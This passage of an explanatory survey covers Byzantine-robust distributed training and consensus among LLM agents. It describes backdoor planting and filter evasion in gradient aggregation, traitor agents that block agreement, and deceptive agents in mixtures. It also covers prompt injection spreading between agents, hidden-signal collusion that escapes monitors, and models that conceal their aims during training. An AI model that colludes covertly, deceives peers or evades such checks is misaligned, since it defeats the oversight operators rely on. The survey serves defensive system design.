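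Suppose an attacker controls 24 of 50 workers and has them all report the same value. If two honest workers happen to report higher values, the attacker's value becomes the median. Baruch and colleagues calculate that the attacker can shift the median by 1.75 standard deviations. This seems too high, because they look for the two honest workers among all 50, when only 26 are honest. Using 26 gives about 1.4. Their experiments used shifts of 1.5 or less.

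In one experiment, 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation while training a model to classify small colour images. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack, and the table shows how much of that it lost under each rule. The Bulyan rule uses Krum to select several vectors and then takes their trimmed mean.

| Rule | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
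| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the shift, whereas Krum could select a faulty vector and use it undiluted. But a server cannot safely go back to averaging, because a single large vector could then corrupt the result.

The attacker can also use the permitted range to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen signal. When 12 of 51 workers were corrupted and the server used a trimmed mean, the model gave the attacker's answer for 81% of images that had a small bright square in one corner. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell to 55.6%, a drop the server might not notice.

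The defence is to use the workers' history. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that any aggregation rule that cannot link a worker's messages across rounds leaves an error that further training cannot remove. In its method, each worker sends momentum, a running average of its own gradients. Averaging over about 100 rounds shrinks random noise to roughly a tenth of its size but leaves a constant shift unchanged, so a shift of one standard deviation becomes a shift of ten, which is easy to detect. This only works if the same workers stay faulty throughout, because an attacker who moves from node to node can avoid building up a suspicious history.

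### When workers hold different data

Momentum cannot help when honest workers disagree because their data differ. Such differences are normal in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals or phones train a shared model without handing over their data.

Suppose five workers each have a preferred value for a single parameter, and the goal is to average the honest workers' values. Four workers report 0 and one reports 10.

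- If the fifth worker is faulty, the goal is 0.
- If the fifth worker is honest but has unusual data, and one of the other four is faulty, the goal is (0 + 0 + 0 + 10)/4 = 2.5.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any value it chooses is at least 1.25 away from the goal in one of them. More rounds don't help, because the workers can keep sending the same messages. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove that no training algorithm can avoid such an error, which grows with the share of faulty workers and with how much the honest workers' data differ.

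The example also gives a lower bound on κ. If the four workers reporting 0 are honest, they agree exactly, so a rule with a finite κ must output 0. If the honest reports are instead 0, 0, 0 and 10, the rule still outputs 0, but their average is 2.5, so its squared error is 2.5² = 6.25. These reports have an average squared distance of 18.75 from their average, so κ must be at least 6.25/18.75 = 1/3. In general, κ is at least f/(n − 2f).

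Some rules lose accuracy when workers hold different data, even if no worker is faulty. In a test on handwritten digits, where some digits were much more common than others and the data was unevenly divided among workers, the median reached 80% accuracy and the plain average reached 99%. The median mostly followed the workers with common digits and ignored the rest. A faulty worker can exploit this by copying one honest worker, which gives that worker's data extra weight. In another test, digits were evenly represented but each worker held different data. When five of the 25 workers copied an honest worker, Krum's accuracy fell to 37%, while averaging still reached 93%.

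The same paper proposes bucketing, in which the server averages the vectors in random pairs before applying the rule, so that the inputs are more alike. This raised Krum's accuracy under the copying attack to 53% and the median's from 64% to 79%. But one faulty worker corrupts its pair's average, so the share of faulty inputs can double.

The error can disappear if one setting of the parameters fits all the honest workers' data. Their gradients then all approach zero near that setting, so a faulty gradient stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that very large models typically meet this condition.

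### What the rules achieve now

Recent theoretical work has mostly made the limits of robust training exact. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove matching upper and lower bounds for training with robust rules. Without momentum, random noise and differences in the data each cause an error that remains however long training lasts. Momentum removes only the error caused by noise.

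They describe the differences with two numbers, G and B. The squared difference between an honest worker's gradient and the overall honest gradient, averaged over the honest workers, is at most G² plus the product of B² and the squared length of the overall gradient. Their guarantee requires κB² < 1. Since κ is at least f/(n − 2f), f must be less than n/(2 + B²). With B = 1, fewer than a third of the workers may be faulty, even though the server is reliable. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, had already shown that when workers hold different data, the tolerable share of faulty workers falls below one half.

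MultiKrum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest Krum scores, has long been more popular than Krum but had no proof of robustness. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supply one. For 100 workers, 10 of them faulty, their formulas give the following ranges for the best possible κ:

| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |
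| MultiKrum, averaging 90 vectors | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |

Aggregation rules with stronger guarantees exist, but they are hard to run on large language models. Many require finding the direction in which the gradients vary most, which takes too much computation with billions of parameters. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) identifies RandEigen, which works on random lower-dimensional projections, as the strongest rule whose guarantee holds in practice.

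Researchers have also found a way to get past RandEigen, for a benign purpose. Clients put a statistical watermark in their training text so that they can later prove that a model learned from it. RandEigen removed most existing watermarks, so the researchers adjusted the updates to resemble ordinary ones. With 13.3% of the data watermarked, the chance of seeing such a strong signal in a model that had not trained on the watermarked text was about 5 in 100 billion. A small, consistent signal can thus survive the best practical filter, and an attacker could probably use the same method.

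### What open training runs use

Some projects now train language models on machines that belong to strangers. Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, lets anyone join and pays participants for useful work. A validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much the model's error falls on a small sample of text. Gauntlet also assigns each participant its own data and checks that the update helps more on that data than on other data, which exposes participants who copy others' updates. The system then scales the updates of the 15 highest-ranked participants to the same length and averages them with equal weight.

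Lidin and colleagues avoided more complex robust rules because many use a lot of resources or slow down training. They acknowledge that the validator may miss some malicious participants. It might well miss one who plants a backdoor, because a backdoor need not worsen the model's results on ordinary text.

*Covenant-72B* (2026), by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, reports using the same approach to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for the older LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. The approach evidently coped with the participants who took part, but the result doesn't test it against a determined attacker.

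Averaging isn't an option when a model's layers are split into stages on different machines, because each stage's output is the next one's input. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages. The verifiers compare each message with a running average of earlier ones and ban workers that deviate repeatedly. The method worked with up to 176 workers and models of up to 4 billion parameters, and it caught strong attacks more often than weak ones. It assumes that the first and last stages are honest and that fewer than half the workers at any other stage are malicious.

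Checking the computation itself can give a firmer guarantee. In *Verde* (2025), a client gives the same task to several providers. If their results differ, a referee uses binary search to find the first step on which they disagree and reruns only that step. The search takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. The result is correct if at least one provider is honest, but the client pays for the work at least twice, and honest providers must get exactly the same results, including rounding.

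Recomputing only some training steps takes less computation. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a trusted hardware component recomputes random steps and stops the run if its result differs from the reported one by more than a set tolerance. If it checks 1% of steps, it has a more than 99% chance of catching a machine that cheats in 500 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one that cheats in a single step. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks because some attacks ruin a model within a few steps.

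Cryptographic proofs would let a server check a result without redoing the work. But according to *Game of Coding* (2026), producing them takes a lot of computation, and most proof systems require exact arithmetic, while training uses rounded numbers. Checking is more practical when workers only generate text. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), untrusted machines generate a model's practice answers for reinforcement learning, and validators check the answers much faster than the machines produce them. The training itself runs on separate machines.

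## What happens when language-model agents must reach agreement?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the messages or actions. Developers often give several agents the same task and need one answer from the group. Byzantine protocols are designed to produce such agreement, but they assume that a correct node follows its rules exactly. An LLM agent has only instructions in ordinary language, and it may respond to them differently each time.

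### A number game with nothing at stake

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether such agents can agree at all. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one number. No agent gains anything from a particular outcome. Each round has two steps:

1. Every agent reads a summary of the previous round, then sends all the others a number and a short justification.
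2. Every agent votes to stop or to continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

Consensus is valid if all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. If the game stops in any other state, the consensus is invalid. If the rounds run out, the agents have not reached consensus.

When the game had no traitors, the LLM agents reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of runs. An ordinary program would succeed in one round under the same conditions, for example by having every agent adopt agent 1's number. The LLM agents ran on two small open models from one family.

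| Runs without traitors | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt says traitors may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt doesn't mention traitors | 75.4% |
| Both models, 4 agents | 46.6% |
| Both models, 16 agents | 33.3% |

Most failures were stalls in which the agents never converged or never voted to stop. Warning the agents about traitors made stalls more common, even when there were no traitors, and roughly doubled the time Qwen3-14B took to converge.

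The researchers then grouped eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one to four traitors, whose prompts told them to prevent agreement while seeming cooperative. Even one traitor sharply reduced the success rate. The traitors mostly blocked agreement and rarely got the honest agents to settle on an invalid number.

These traitors were weaker than Byzantine nodes because they had to send the same message to everyone and could not impersonate others or suppress messages. On such a broadcast channel, more than 2f nodes are enough to tolerate f traitors, so a classical protocol could get the eight honest agents to agree on a number despite the four traitors.

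The stop vote probably caused some of the stalls. It counts all agents, including traitors, who were told in their prompts that voting to continue was usually best. With three traitors there are 11 agents, and stopping takes eight votes, so if the traitors vote to continue, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. With one traitor, six of the eight honest agents are enough.

The validity rule is also stricter than any protocol can guarantee, because a traitor can claim any starting number. If all nine agents seem to have started with different numbers, the group cannot know which one is the traitor's. This has little effect on the results here because invalid outcomes were rare.

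The results are rough. Berdoz and colleagues ran each setting 25 times, so a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 68%. They report 600 runs without traitors, but the 12 settings they list would account for only 300. They tested one attack strategy and one family of models. The larger model did four times as well as the smaller one, so the success rates are weak evidence of how today's leading models would do.

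### Adding a filter in ordinary code

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a varying number of traitors, all running on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They dropped the stop vote and the validity rule. The game lasted a fixed number of rounds, and the honest agents succeeded if they ended on the same number.

With 15 honest agents, the condition n ≥ 3f + 1 allows up to seven traitors. The agents often failed with far fewer, and even without traitors they failed to reach agreement in 10% to 40% of runs at the settings tested.

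The researchers then put a filter between the agents. Before an honest agent sees the others' numbers, a few lines of code delete the f highest and f lowest, as the trimmed mean does with gradients. If f is 2 and the numbers are 2, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 48, the agent sees only 21, 22 and 23. In ten trials per setting, the filter raised the success rate from 10% to 100% with two traitors and from 30% to 100% with four. It also worked when f was set to six and there were fewer traitors.

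The filter kept working with more than seven traitors, which doesn't contradict the theory. The bound means that some attack succeeds above that number, but these traitors used a poor one. Their prompts told them to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter cuts, and they didn't know the filter existed. Anand and Pappas point out that a traitor could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range.

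### The claim of six bad agents in seven

Under the classical bound, seven nodes can tolerate at most two Byzantine faults. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven LLM agents kept working with six "Byzantine" members, and concludes that such groups often tolerate more faults than the bound allows.

However, their Byzantine agents were weaker models that tried to answer correctly. In one set of experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo played the six bad agents and GPT-4o mini the good one. Each task had only 10 questions, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. The bad agents still did fairly well. In one maths test, 70% of the seven agents' first answers were correct, or 49 of 70. Even if the good agent got all 10 right, the six bad ones must have got at least 39 of their 60 right, whereas worst-case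 liars would have got none right.

The test also does not address the classical bound, which limits when two correct nodes can be sure of making the same decision. With only one correct node, there is no other for it to disagree with. A lieutenant in the generals' problem also cannot work out which order the commander gave, whereas an agent can solve a school maths problem itself and recognize a wrong answer. The experiments show that a good answer can spread through a group of weaker models when its members can judge it, but they do not overturn the classical bound.

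The method that Zheng and colleagues propose relies on confidence. Each agent attaches a number between 0 and 1 to its answer. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. They obtain the number in two ways:

- They ask the model how confident it is. On the maths questions, with every agent connected to every other, this raised the agents' average accuracy from 70% to 90%. On questions that test whether models needlessly refuse harmless requests, it rose only from 26% to 30%, and it fell when the agents were connected in some other ways.
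- They train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. With every agent connected, all seven agents then ended up with the right answer to every question, although only one in seven had started with it.

The classifier needs access to every agent's internal state, including the traitors'. If a traitor runs on someone else's computer, the other agents see only the confidence score it sends, which can be any number. Suppose six agents answer 35 with confidence 0.9, and a traitor answers 50 with confidence 1.0. Under the rule, all six adopt 50, and adding more agents that answer 35 with confidence 0.9 would not change the result.

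### Letting the receiver judge

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this attack and propose a remedy, in which agents ignore the confidence that others report:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores each of them itself.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own. F is the largest number of bad neighbours it expects.
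4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the group repeats the exchange for six rounds.

The table shows the average accuracy of the stronger honest agents before and after the exchange, in fully connected groups of seven. The first three tests each had two weaker honest agents and one liar, which gave wrong answers with a claimed confidence of 1.0. The last had three liars and four strong agents.

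| Questions | Strong model | Reported confidence | Receiver's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 (maths competition) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (maths competition) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Receiver-side scoring prevented the collapse, but in these four tests the strong agents would have done better alone. The exchange helped in other tests, including a larger set of maths problems with small open models, where it raised the weak agents from 42% to 55% and the strong ones from 68% to 72%. With seven agents, it takes 91 model calls per question instead of seven.

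The accompanying proof guarantees only that every answer an agent keeps scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. It does not guarantee that the honest agents end up with the same answer or that the scores are right, so a convincing wrong answer can survive the filter. Lee and colleagues identify overconfidence as a key cause of failure, because an agent that is sure of its own mistake may discard the right answers. They tested only groups of seven and nine agents and one kind of liar.

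### One deceptive agent in a mixture

Scoring the messages it receives cannot help an agent that lacks the information to judge them. This is a risk in a "mixture of agents", where agents in one layer write answers, agents in the next layer improve on them, and a single agent writes the final version. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested mixtures of seven agents, with two layers of three before the final one.

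In one test, a judge preferred the mixture's answers to general questions over those of an older GPT-4 model 49.2% of the time. With one deceptive agent in the mixture, the figure fell to 37.9%, which eliminated the gain from using a mixture.

The damage was greater on questions about long passages, where the final agent could not see the passage and had to rely on the others' arguments. Wolf and colleagues observed the most damage when they also split the passage among the other agents. The honest mixture answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. Accuracy dropped to 44.3% when one agent in the second layer was deceptive, arguing for a wrong option and against the right one. The final agent scored 37.9% without any help.

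Seven replicas running PBFT would tolerate two faulty ones, so this result comes from the mixture's design, which takes no vote and passes everything through a single agent. Because the passage is split among the agents, no two of them can confirm the same fact. Larger final models resisted deception better but still lost a lot of accuracy. Wolf and colleagues report that defences inspired by the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated voting with drawing lots, recovered most of the loss.

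### A panel instead of a leader

Another way to avoid depending on one agent is to have a panel choose among the answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) divides the agents into workers, who answer the question independently, and evaluators, who score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. The evaluators exchange their scores by reliable broadcast, then combine the score vectors for each answer using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Because the distances are not squared, one extreme vector can't pull this point far away, as it can with an average. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

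The scheme assumes a known limit on message delay and an honest majority in each group. It has no leader, so a run of bad leaders cannot delay the result. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, it chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two schemes in which agents vote on a leader's proposal. The comparison favours the leaderless scheme, because Jo and Park did not run a real leader. They assumed it would propose the answer ranked a third of the way down the list for a two-thirds vote, or in the middle for a majority vote.

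A test of resistance to bad evaluators used one example question and eight honest evaluators. The bad evaluators gave full marks to a bad worker's answer and zero to the others. The panel still chose a correct answer with up to six bad evaluators, but with seven it chose the bad worker's, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. As with gradients, a robust rule limits how far bad evaluators can shift the result, but here a limited shift was enough to change the ranking.

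The honest evaluators also disagreed widely. One correct answer received total scores from 19 to 100, and a wrong answer ranked above two correct ones. The more honest scores vary, the more dishonest evaluators can sway the result. The bad answers in these tests were also easy to spot because they contained advertisements and altered numbers.

### Certifying the reasoning as well as the verdict

A Byzantine protocol counts votes for identical values, but two honest agents rarely explain a conclusion in the same words. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) try to make a group of agents agree on meaning. In their tests, 10 agents, up to two of them Byzantine, decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

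The protocol takes the verdict with the most votes and requires at least 2f + 1 = 5 of them. A language model turns each explanation into a vector, and the protocol checks whether five of the explanations behind that verdict point in nearly the same direction. If they do, five agents sign a record that covers both the verdict and the combined meaning of the explanations. Otherwise, if the verdict leads by at least one vote, they sign the verdict alone. If it doesn't, the round ends without a decision.

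While auditing the protocol, the researchers found that two lying agents could determine its verdict. The eight honest agents had voted five to three for "insufficient". Both liars voted "support", which tied the vote at five to five, and the tie-breaking rule favoured "support". The five explanations for "support" were similar enough for the protocol to certify that verdict, although most honest agents had rejected it.

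The fix requires a lead of at least one vote before certifying the reasoning too. This stops the attack but not all similar ones. If four honest agents choose "insufficient", three "support" and one "refute", the two liars can still put "support" ahead by five votes to four. A verdict is certain to be the most popular one among the honest agents only if it leads by more than f votes, which here means at least three.

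The underlying problem is the size of the quorum. If five votes out of 10 are enough, two quorums can form with no agents in common. To guarantee that any two quorums share more than two agents, each needs seven votes, and a verdict with seven votes leads by at least four.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whenever enough explanations match to guarantee the right verdict, the vote count alone guarantees it, so checking the reasoning makes the verdict no safer. In their tests, the protocol reached decisions on the same questions as a signed majority vote.

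Checking the reasoning could still expose an agent that votes correctly but gives false reasons. The vector comparison did this poorly. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught at most 8% of such attacks, while a simple comparison of the wording caught between 38% and 80%. Honest explanations differed more from one another than false explanations differed from honest ones. Small shifts exploit the same weakness in distributed training. A stricter format for the explanations reduced the differences among honest ones twentyfold.

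### How often models make the same mistake

All these schemes need most honest agents to be right, or at least to make different mistakes. If a question misleads five of seven agents into the same wrong answer, those five can form a quorum even if no agent is malicious.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. The rate was 60% on a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that replacing weak models with better ones makes a group's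 errors more similar.

Shared errors can make majority voting much less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about one question in seven, the majority vote was wrong even though at least one of the models had the right answer.

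A common formula gives the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts at competition maths with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. Adding more attempts can never raise that number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, which here is about 3.3. Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, did not help. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty such estimates are worth only 1.65 independent ones.

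Even accurate pairwise correlations can fail to reveal the worst case, in which every model fails at once. Suppose two groups of three models each answer four questions. In the first group, all three models get the first question right, and a different pair gets each of the other questions wrong. In the second group, all three get the first question wrong, and a different single model gets each of the others wrong. In both groups, every model fails on two questions and every pair fails together on one, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But only the second group has a question that every model gets wrong, so that no vote could get it right.

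Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones of mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Neither voting among these models nor choosing one model's answer could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy on these problems. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% is 3.0% to 8.1%, and with so few cases, even a handful of mistakes in the answer key would change the figure noticeably. In the same preprint, errors on a mixed set of questions were slightly less correlated between models from different companies (0.46) than between models from the same company (0.53).

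Accounting for shared errors makes a group's performance easier to predict. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models. They estimated error rates and correlations from half of the cases and used them to predict committees' losses from mistakes on the other half. A model with independent errors explained 84% of the variation in those losses, and one with correlated errors explained 97%. In their theoretical model, adding members cannot reduce a majority vote's error rate to zero when errors are shared. The number of approvals a committee should require can also depend on whether its members tend to err together on good cases or on bad ones.

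## Should AI components be modelled as Byzantine participants?

Suppose a company lets LLM agents manage its cloud servers, and a change proposed by one agent takes effect only after several others approve it. To decide how many approvals to require, the designers need a fault model for the agents. The Byzantine model is the obvious candidate because it allows any behaviour. It suits some failures of AI components well, but by itself it gives no protection against a group of agents that follow the protocol and approve a bad change together.

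### A fault model without motives

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, would run 3f + 1 AI modules on the same input and act only on an output that a quorum supports. With f = 1, this means four modules, three of which must agree. The modules should differ in design and training data. Nothing should connect them except the voting protocol, so that a faulty module can influence the others only through its vote.

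The main advantage is that designers don't need to explain why an agent misbehaves. Suppose one of the four agents proposes opening a database to the whole internet. It may have misread an error message or followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a log file, a technique called prompt injection. Or the model may have concealed its aims during training and testing. The other three outvote it in each case. Lee and colleagues' definition of Byzantine agents likewise covers both agents that lie and agents that try to answer correctly but fail, because the other agents cannot tell the difference.

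Defences that target a single cause have gaps. deVadoss and Artzt note that attackers can word a prompt so that a model complies with harmful requests it was trained to refuse, that mathematical verification does not scale to large models, and that a lone monitor has no backup if it misses something. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a model will deceive its users. SIFT's designers adopted the Byzantine model for a similar reason.

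deVadoss and Artzt report no experiments. They cite the Space Shuttle's four voting computers as evidence that the approach works, but on STS-124 those computers voted out two healthy members because they had not first agreed on what they had received. AI modules could fail in the same way. deVadoss and Artzt suggest broadcasting sensor readings to every module, which is what the shuttle did. The modules would also need to compare what they received before they acted on it.

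### Agents that answer differently each time

State machine replication works only if non-faulty replicas give the same outputs for the same requests, and Castro and Liskov make this a requirement of PBFT. An LLM agent usually chooses its words partly at random, so two copies of an agent can respond differently to the same request. Four non-faulty agents might propose four different ways to repair a server, and no two votes would match.

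*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) concludes that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes agents behave deterministically and verifiably, so its guarantees do not apply to networks of LLM agents.

Castro and Liskov's PBFT lets faulty nodes behave arbitrarily and requires only the correct replicas to be deterministic. That requirement comes from replicated execution, not from agreement, since Ben-Or's protocol relies on random choices by its correct nodes to reach agreement. PBFT does not need to verify behaviour, because its backups replace a primary when requests stop executing, whether or not the primary lied. Chu objects that compromised agents turn bad gradually, but PBFT's guarantee covers a node that behaves well for a year and then misbehaves, as long as no more than f nodes are faulty in total. Chu credits Jo and Park with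 a proof that randomly varying agents need new methods, but the system Jo and Park built runs such agents on reliable broadcast, a standard Byzantine tool.

That leaves the narrower problem that healthy agents may disagree, which ordinary software has too. Zhao, in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance for Nondeterministic Applications*, observes that all practical applications contain some nondeterminism. Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić (2016), in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication*, describe two remedies that bear on agents:

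- A leader makes all the random choices, and the other nodes validate them before anyone executes the request. With agents, one proposes a specific command and the others vote yes or no. Their votes can match even if their reasoning differs.
- Every node runs the request provisionally, and then all of them compare outputs. If a few outputs differ, the protocol discards those. If too many differ, it drops the request. Cachin and colleagues designed this protocol, Sieve, for programs that only occasionally give different outputs, so it would drop most requests if agents wrote free text.

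The leader approach also avoids treating legitimate differences between agents as faults. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can be authorized and correct while reasoning differently from its peers. Suppose four of ten healthy agents prefer a different but equally good repair. A protocol that treated every deviation as a fault would count four faults, one more than ten nodes can tolerate. If the agents only judge whether the leader's proposed repair is acceptable, all ten can approve it.

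Making sure that votes refer to the same thing takes some care. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu) describes two agents that grant the same access to a storage folder but list the fields of the rule in a different order. A protocol that compares fingerprints of the two texts treats them as different. A small program can fix this by sorting the fields first. A rule that contains a wildcard is harder to handle, because one validator may take the wildcard to include subfolders and another may not. Their votes then match even though they have approved different things.

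An agent can also stay outside the replicated program, like the sensor in Schneider's example. It submits commands as requests, which deterministic replicas order and execute. PBFT then protects the sequence of commands, regardless of how the agent chose them.

### Agents that a message can corrupt

In the classical model, a message can give a correct node false information, but it cannot make the node stop following its protocol. LLM agents lack this protection because instructions and data reach them as the same kind of text. A hijacked agent can hijack its peers by sending them a message. Chu points out that the number of compromised agents may therefore grow while the system runs, whereas the classical model fixes a limit in advance. This objection is much stronger than the one about determinism.

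Suppose seven agents discuss a decision, so that f = 2, and an attacker has hijacked one of them. If that agent's message hijacks each of the other six with probability 0.1, independently, the chance that it hijacks at least two of them is about 11%. At least three of the seven would then be faulty after one round of discussion, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The theory covers adversaries who choose their victims during the run, and PBFT with proactive recovery covers intruders who move from replica to replica, but neither helps if the conversation itself pushes the number of faulty agents past f. He and Yu offer two ways to account for this. Designers can raise f to include every agent an attacker could influence during the run, or they can assume that agents will approve the worst thing an attacker could get them to approve.

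Designers can also restrict agents to sending one another only "approve" or "reject", so that a hijacked agent cannot send a persuasive message. But the agents then can't read one another's answers, and doing so raised accuracy in some of Lee and colleagues' tests.

Agents still have to read the proposal and the evidence for it, so an attacker can hide instructions in the proposal that reach all the validators at once. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) lists this as a separate attack. Its validators run without network access and can only read data, so a hijacked validator can only cast a bad vote. But if one text can hijack every validator, the realistic value of f is n, and no quorum helps. Using different models may reduce the risk because, as Chu notes, a text that works on one family of models may fail on another.

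### Agents that coordinate without permission

None of the hardware failures described earlier involved faulty components working together, but AI agents may do so more easily. Agents that write free text to one another can hide signals in their choice of words. Chu estimates that ordinary messages have room for several hidden bits per token, and two agents need only one bit to agree on a yes-or-no vote. A monitor trained on known codes may miss new ones. Chu reports that one method, which reads agents' internal activations, perfectly detected the kinds of collusion it was trained on but did much worse on others.

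A Byzantine protocol tolerates collusion among up to f faulty nodes, but more than f agents may collude. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents and intends to keep them isolated, but all of them can write to one shared folder. If 40 of them use the folder to agree on how to vote, that is more than the 33 Byzantine nodes a group of 100 can tolerate.

deVadoss and Artzt's proposal depends on the absence of any such folder. Designers therefore need to search for forgotten connections between agents before they choose f.

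### Copies that share their faults

Two preprints by He and Yu contradict each other on whether Byzantine fault tolerance assumes that nodes fail independently. "Semantic Quorum Assurance" says it does, while "The Honest Quorum Problem", published a month later, says that Byzantine nodes may collude. Castro and Liskov allow an adversary to coordinate the faulty nodes, but they also assume independent failures, and recommend different software, passwords and administrators for each replica to make this assumption plausible. Their proof requires only that at most f replicas are faulty.

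It is hard to justify assuming that AI components fail independently, because the cheapest way to get seven agents is to run one model seven times. He and Yu prove a lower bound on the resulting risk. Suppose five of seven validators are copies of one model, and five approvals are enough to pass a change. If a blind spot makes all the copies approve a certain dangerous change with probability 2%, the committee approves it at least 2% of the time. Adding more copies does not lower this bound as long as the copies can reach the threshold by themselves.

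Random variation complicates replication, but it also helps a little in tolerating errors. Castro and Liskov concluded that replicating ordinary programs can hide errors that strike replicas independently, including nondeterministic ones. Similarly, copies of the same model can outvote a slip that an agent makes in one run out of ten, but not a misunderstanding that appears in every run.

Kim and colleagues found that models tend to share wrong answers even across companies, which limits the usual remedy for shared errors, using models from different companies. According to He and Yu, customers of a commercial model usually cannot inspect its training data, so they can't check what two models have in common. Validators that read the same outdated report may also make the same mistake whatever models they run on. As a precaution, the system in "Semantic Quorum Assurance" may treat validators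 as perfectly correlated, in effect counting them as one voter, if they share a model family and nobody has measured how their errors relate.

### Healthy agents that approve the wrong thing

Suppose an operator asks for a read-only service account to be given permission to change a production system. Each validator checks the same request and signs a vote. A quorum approves, but the change breaks a rule that separates the two parts of the system. No node has equivocated, missed a deadline or forged anything.

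In "The Honest Quorum Problem", He and Yu call a wrong judgement by a node that follows the protocol an epistemic fault. A bad change can pass if many validators wrongly approve it. Scattered errors can also keep a good change from ever collecting enough votes, as when some validators reject it, some abstain and some run out of time.

A Byzantine node may do anything, including vote on time for a bad proposal, so a designer could count these validators as Byzantine. He and Yu agree that this is safe but consider it wasteful. A mistaken validator, unlike a Byzantine one, does not vote for two conflicting proposals. If one validator is Byzantine and three others may approve the same bad change, counting all four as Byzantine requires 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 validators. Ten can be enough if the two kinds are counted separately.

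He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on votes can guarantee that an approved change is valid. Take any rule that looks at who signed and what they voted, and suppose it accepts seven approvals of a certain change. Now imagine two situations:

- The change is safe, and seven validators approve it.
- The change is unsafe because of something the evidence does not reveal, and the same seven validators approve it with the same messages.

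The rule receives the same information in both situations, so it accepts the unsafe change too. The three generals proof also relies on an observer who cannot tell two situations apart. To rule out the second situation, the system needs something besides the votes. He and Yu list a program that decides whether a change is valid, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a limit on how many healthy validators will approve the same bad change.

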